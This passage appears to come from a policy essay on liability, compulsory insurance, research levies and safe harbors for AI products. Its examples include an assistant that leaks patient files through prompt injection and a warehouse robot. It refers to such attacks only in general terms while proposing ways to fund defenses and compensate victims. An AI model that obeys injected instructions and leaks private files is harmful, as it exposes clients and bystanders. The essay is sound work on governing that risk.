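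Leung and colleagues consider this dependence on a few models the only new limit on what insurers can cover. They recommend controls before coverage for systems that combine private data, untrusted text and outside communication. According to Claims Journal, some insurers are discussing exclusions for events in which one model causes losses at many organizations. Such an exclusion would protect the insurer from bankruptcy but leave customers uninsured against the worst attack. The cyber insurance market was nearly $15 billion last year, according to the same article, so a single $2 billion attack would equal more than an eighth of it.

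### Conditions for continued sale

A legislature could let a manufacturer keep selling a vulnerable product only if it pays for insurance or research, or meets a set standard.

#### Compulsory insurance

Compulsory insurance covers losses that manufacturers cannot pay, and it turns the risk of a rare disaster into a yearly cost that affects the product's price. Insurers can also charge less for an assistant that resists adaptive attackers. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes compulsory insurance for developers of the most advanced models. They would be strictly liable for certain catastrophes up to a limit well above what they could pay themselves, and nobody else would be liable.

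Making only the developer liable would simplify claims after a catastrophe, but it would be a mistake for ordinary leaks. The hospital that connected the assistant to patients' mail could have prevented the leak and should still have a reason to prevent such losses.

If no insurer offers the required cover, insurers will in effect have banned the product. This is a real possibility given the new exclusions. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) reported that brokers generally expected existing policies to cover most or all of the AI losses seen so far, but that was before Verisk's forms took effect. A legislature should decide in advance whether the government would cover the largest losses or let the product leave the market. It could require insurance for the robot now, because insurers have long experience with industrial injuries. For the assistant, it could require a modest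 amount of cover at first and raise it as claims data accumulate.

#### Paying for research

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that governments insure AI developers against catastrophes too large for private insurers. Developers would have to join the scheme and pay fees based on their risk. Experts, including the developers themselves, would estimate that risk. The fees would help pay for safety research.

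Trout would distribute the money by "quadratic financing", which favors projects that several companies support. A project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of the private contributions. If four companies each give $1 million, the project receives (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)² = $16 million, of which $12 million is public money. If one company gives $4 million, the project receives no public money. This suits research on defenses, because a published defense helps every manufacturer and each would prefer the others to pay for it.

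Trout is concerned with catastrophes, but a smaller version could work for prompt injection. A charge of $1 per user would raise $1 million a year from the assistant in the example, far more than the prize funds of the two attack competitions. The money should go mainly to designs that keep control outside the model and to independent tests, since a complete defense inside the model may be impossible. Research spending should not replace compensation, because it does not help a client whose file has already leaked.

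#### Protection for meeting a standard

A "safe harbor" protects a manufacturer from some lawsuits if it meets a set standard, such as passing adaptive tests and requiring approval for new recipients. The manufacturer then knows what it must do and has much less reason to fear that a jury will later demand more. But a standard can soon become outdated, and a manufacturer with full protection has no reason to exceed it. The protection should therefore expire when the test results do, and should never cover a manufacturer that hid an attack it knew about.

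Complete protection would also bring back the problem with the negligence rule. A manufacturer that met the standard would leave the remaining losses out of its price, and the victims would bear them. In a footnote, Shavell mentions a possible remedy, combining the negligence rule with a tax on the activity. In the example, a manufacturer that met the standard would be safe from lawsuits over leaked files but would pay a levy equal to the remaining expected loss, $4 per user if confirmation worked as assumed. The levy would fund compensation for bystanders.

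A legislature should not extend this protection to injuries caused by the warehouse robot. In the EU, a member state could not do so, because the product liability directive bars national laws that weaken an injured person's claim. In the United States, the injured worker should keep her right to sue, since ordinary liability insurance can cover a crushed foot if the policy does not exclude AI.
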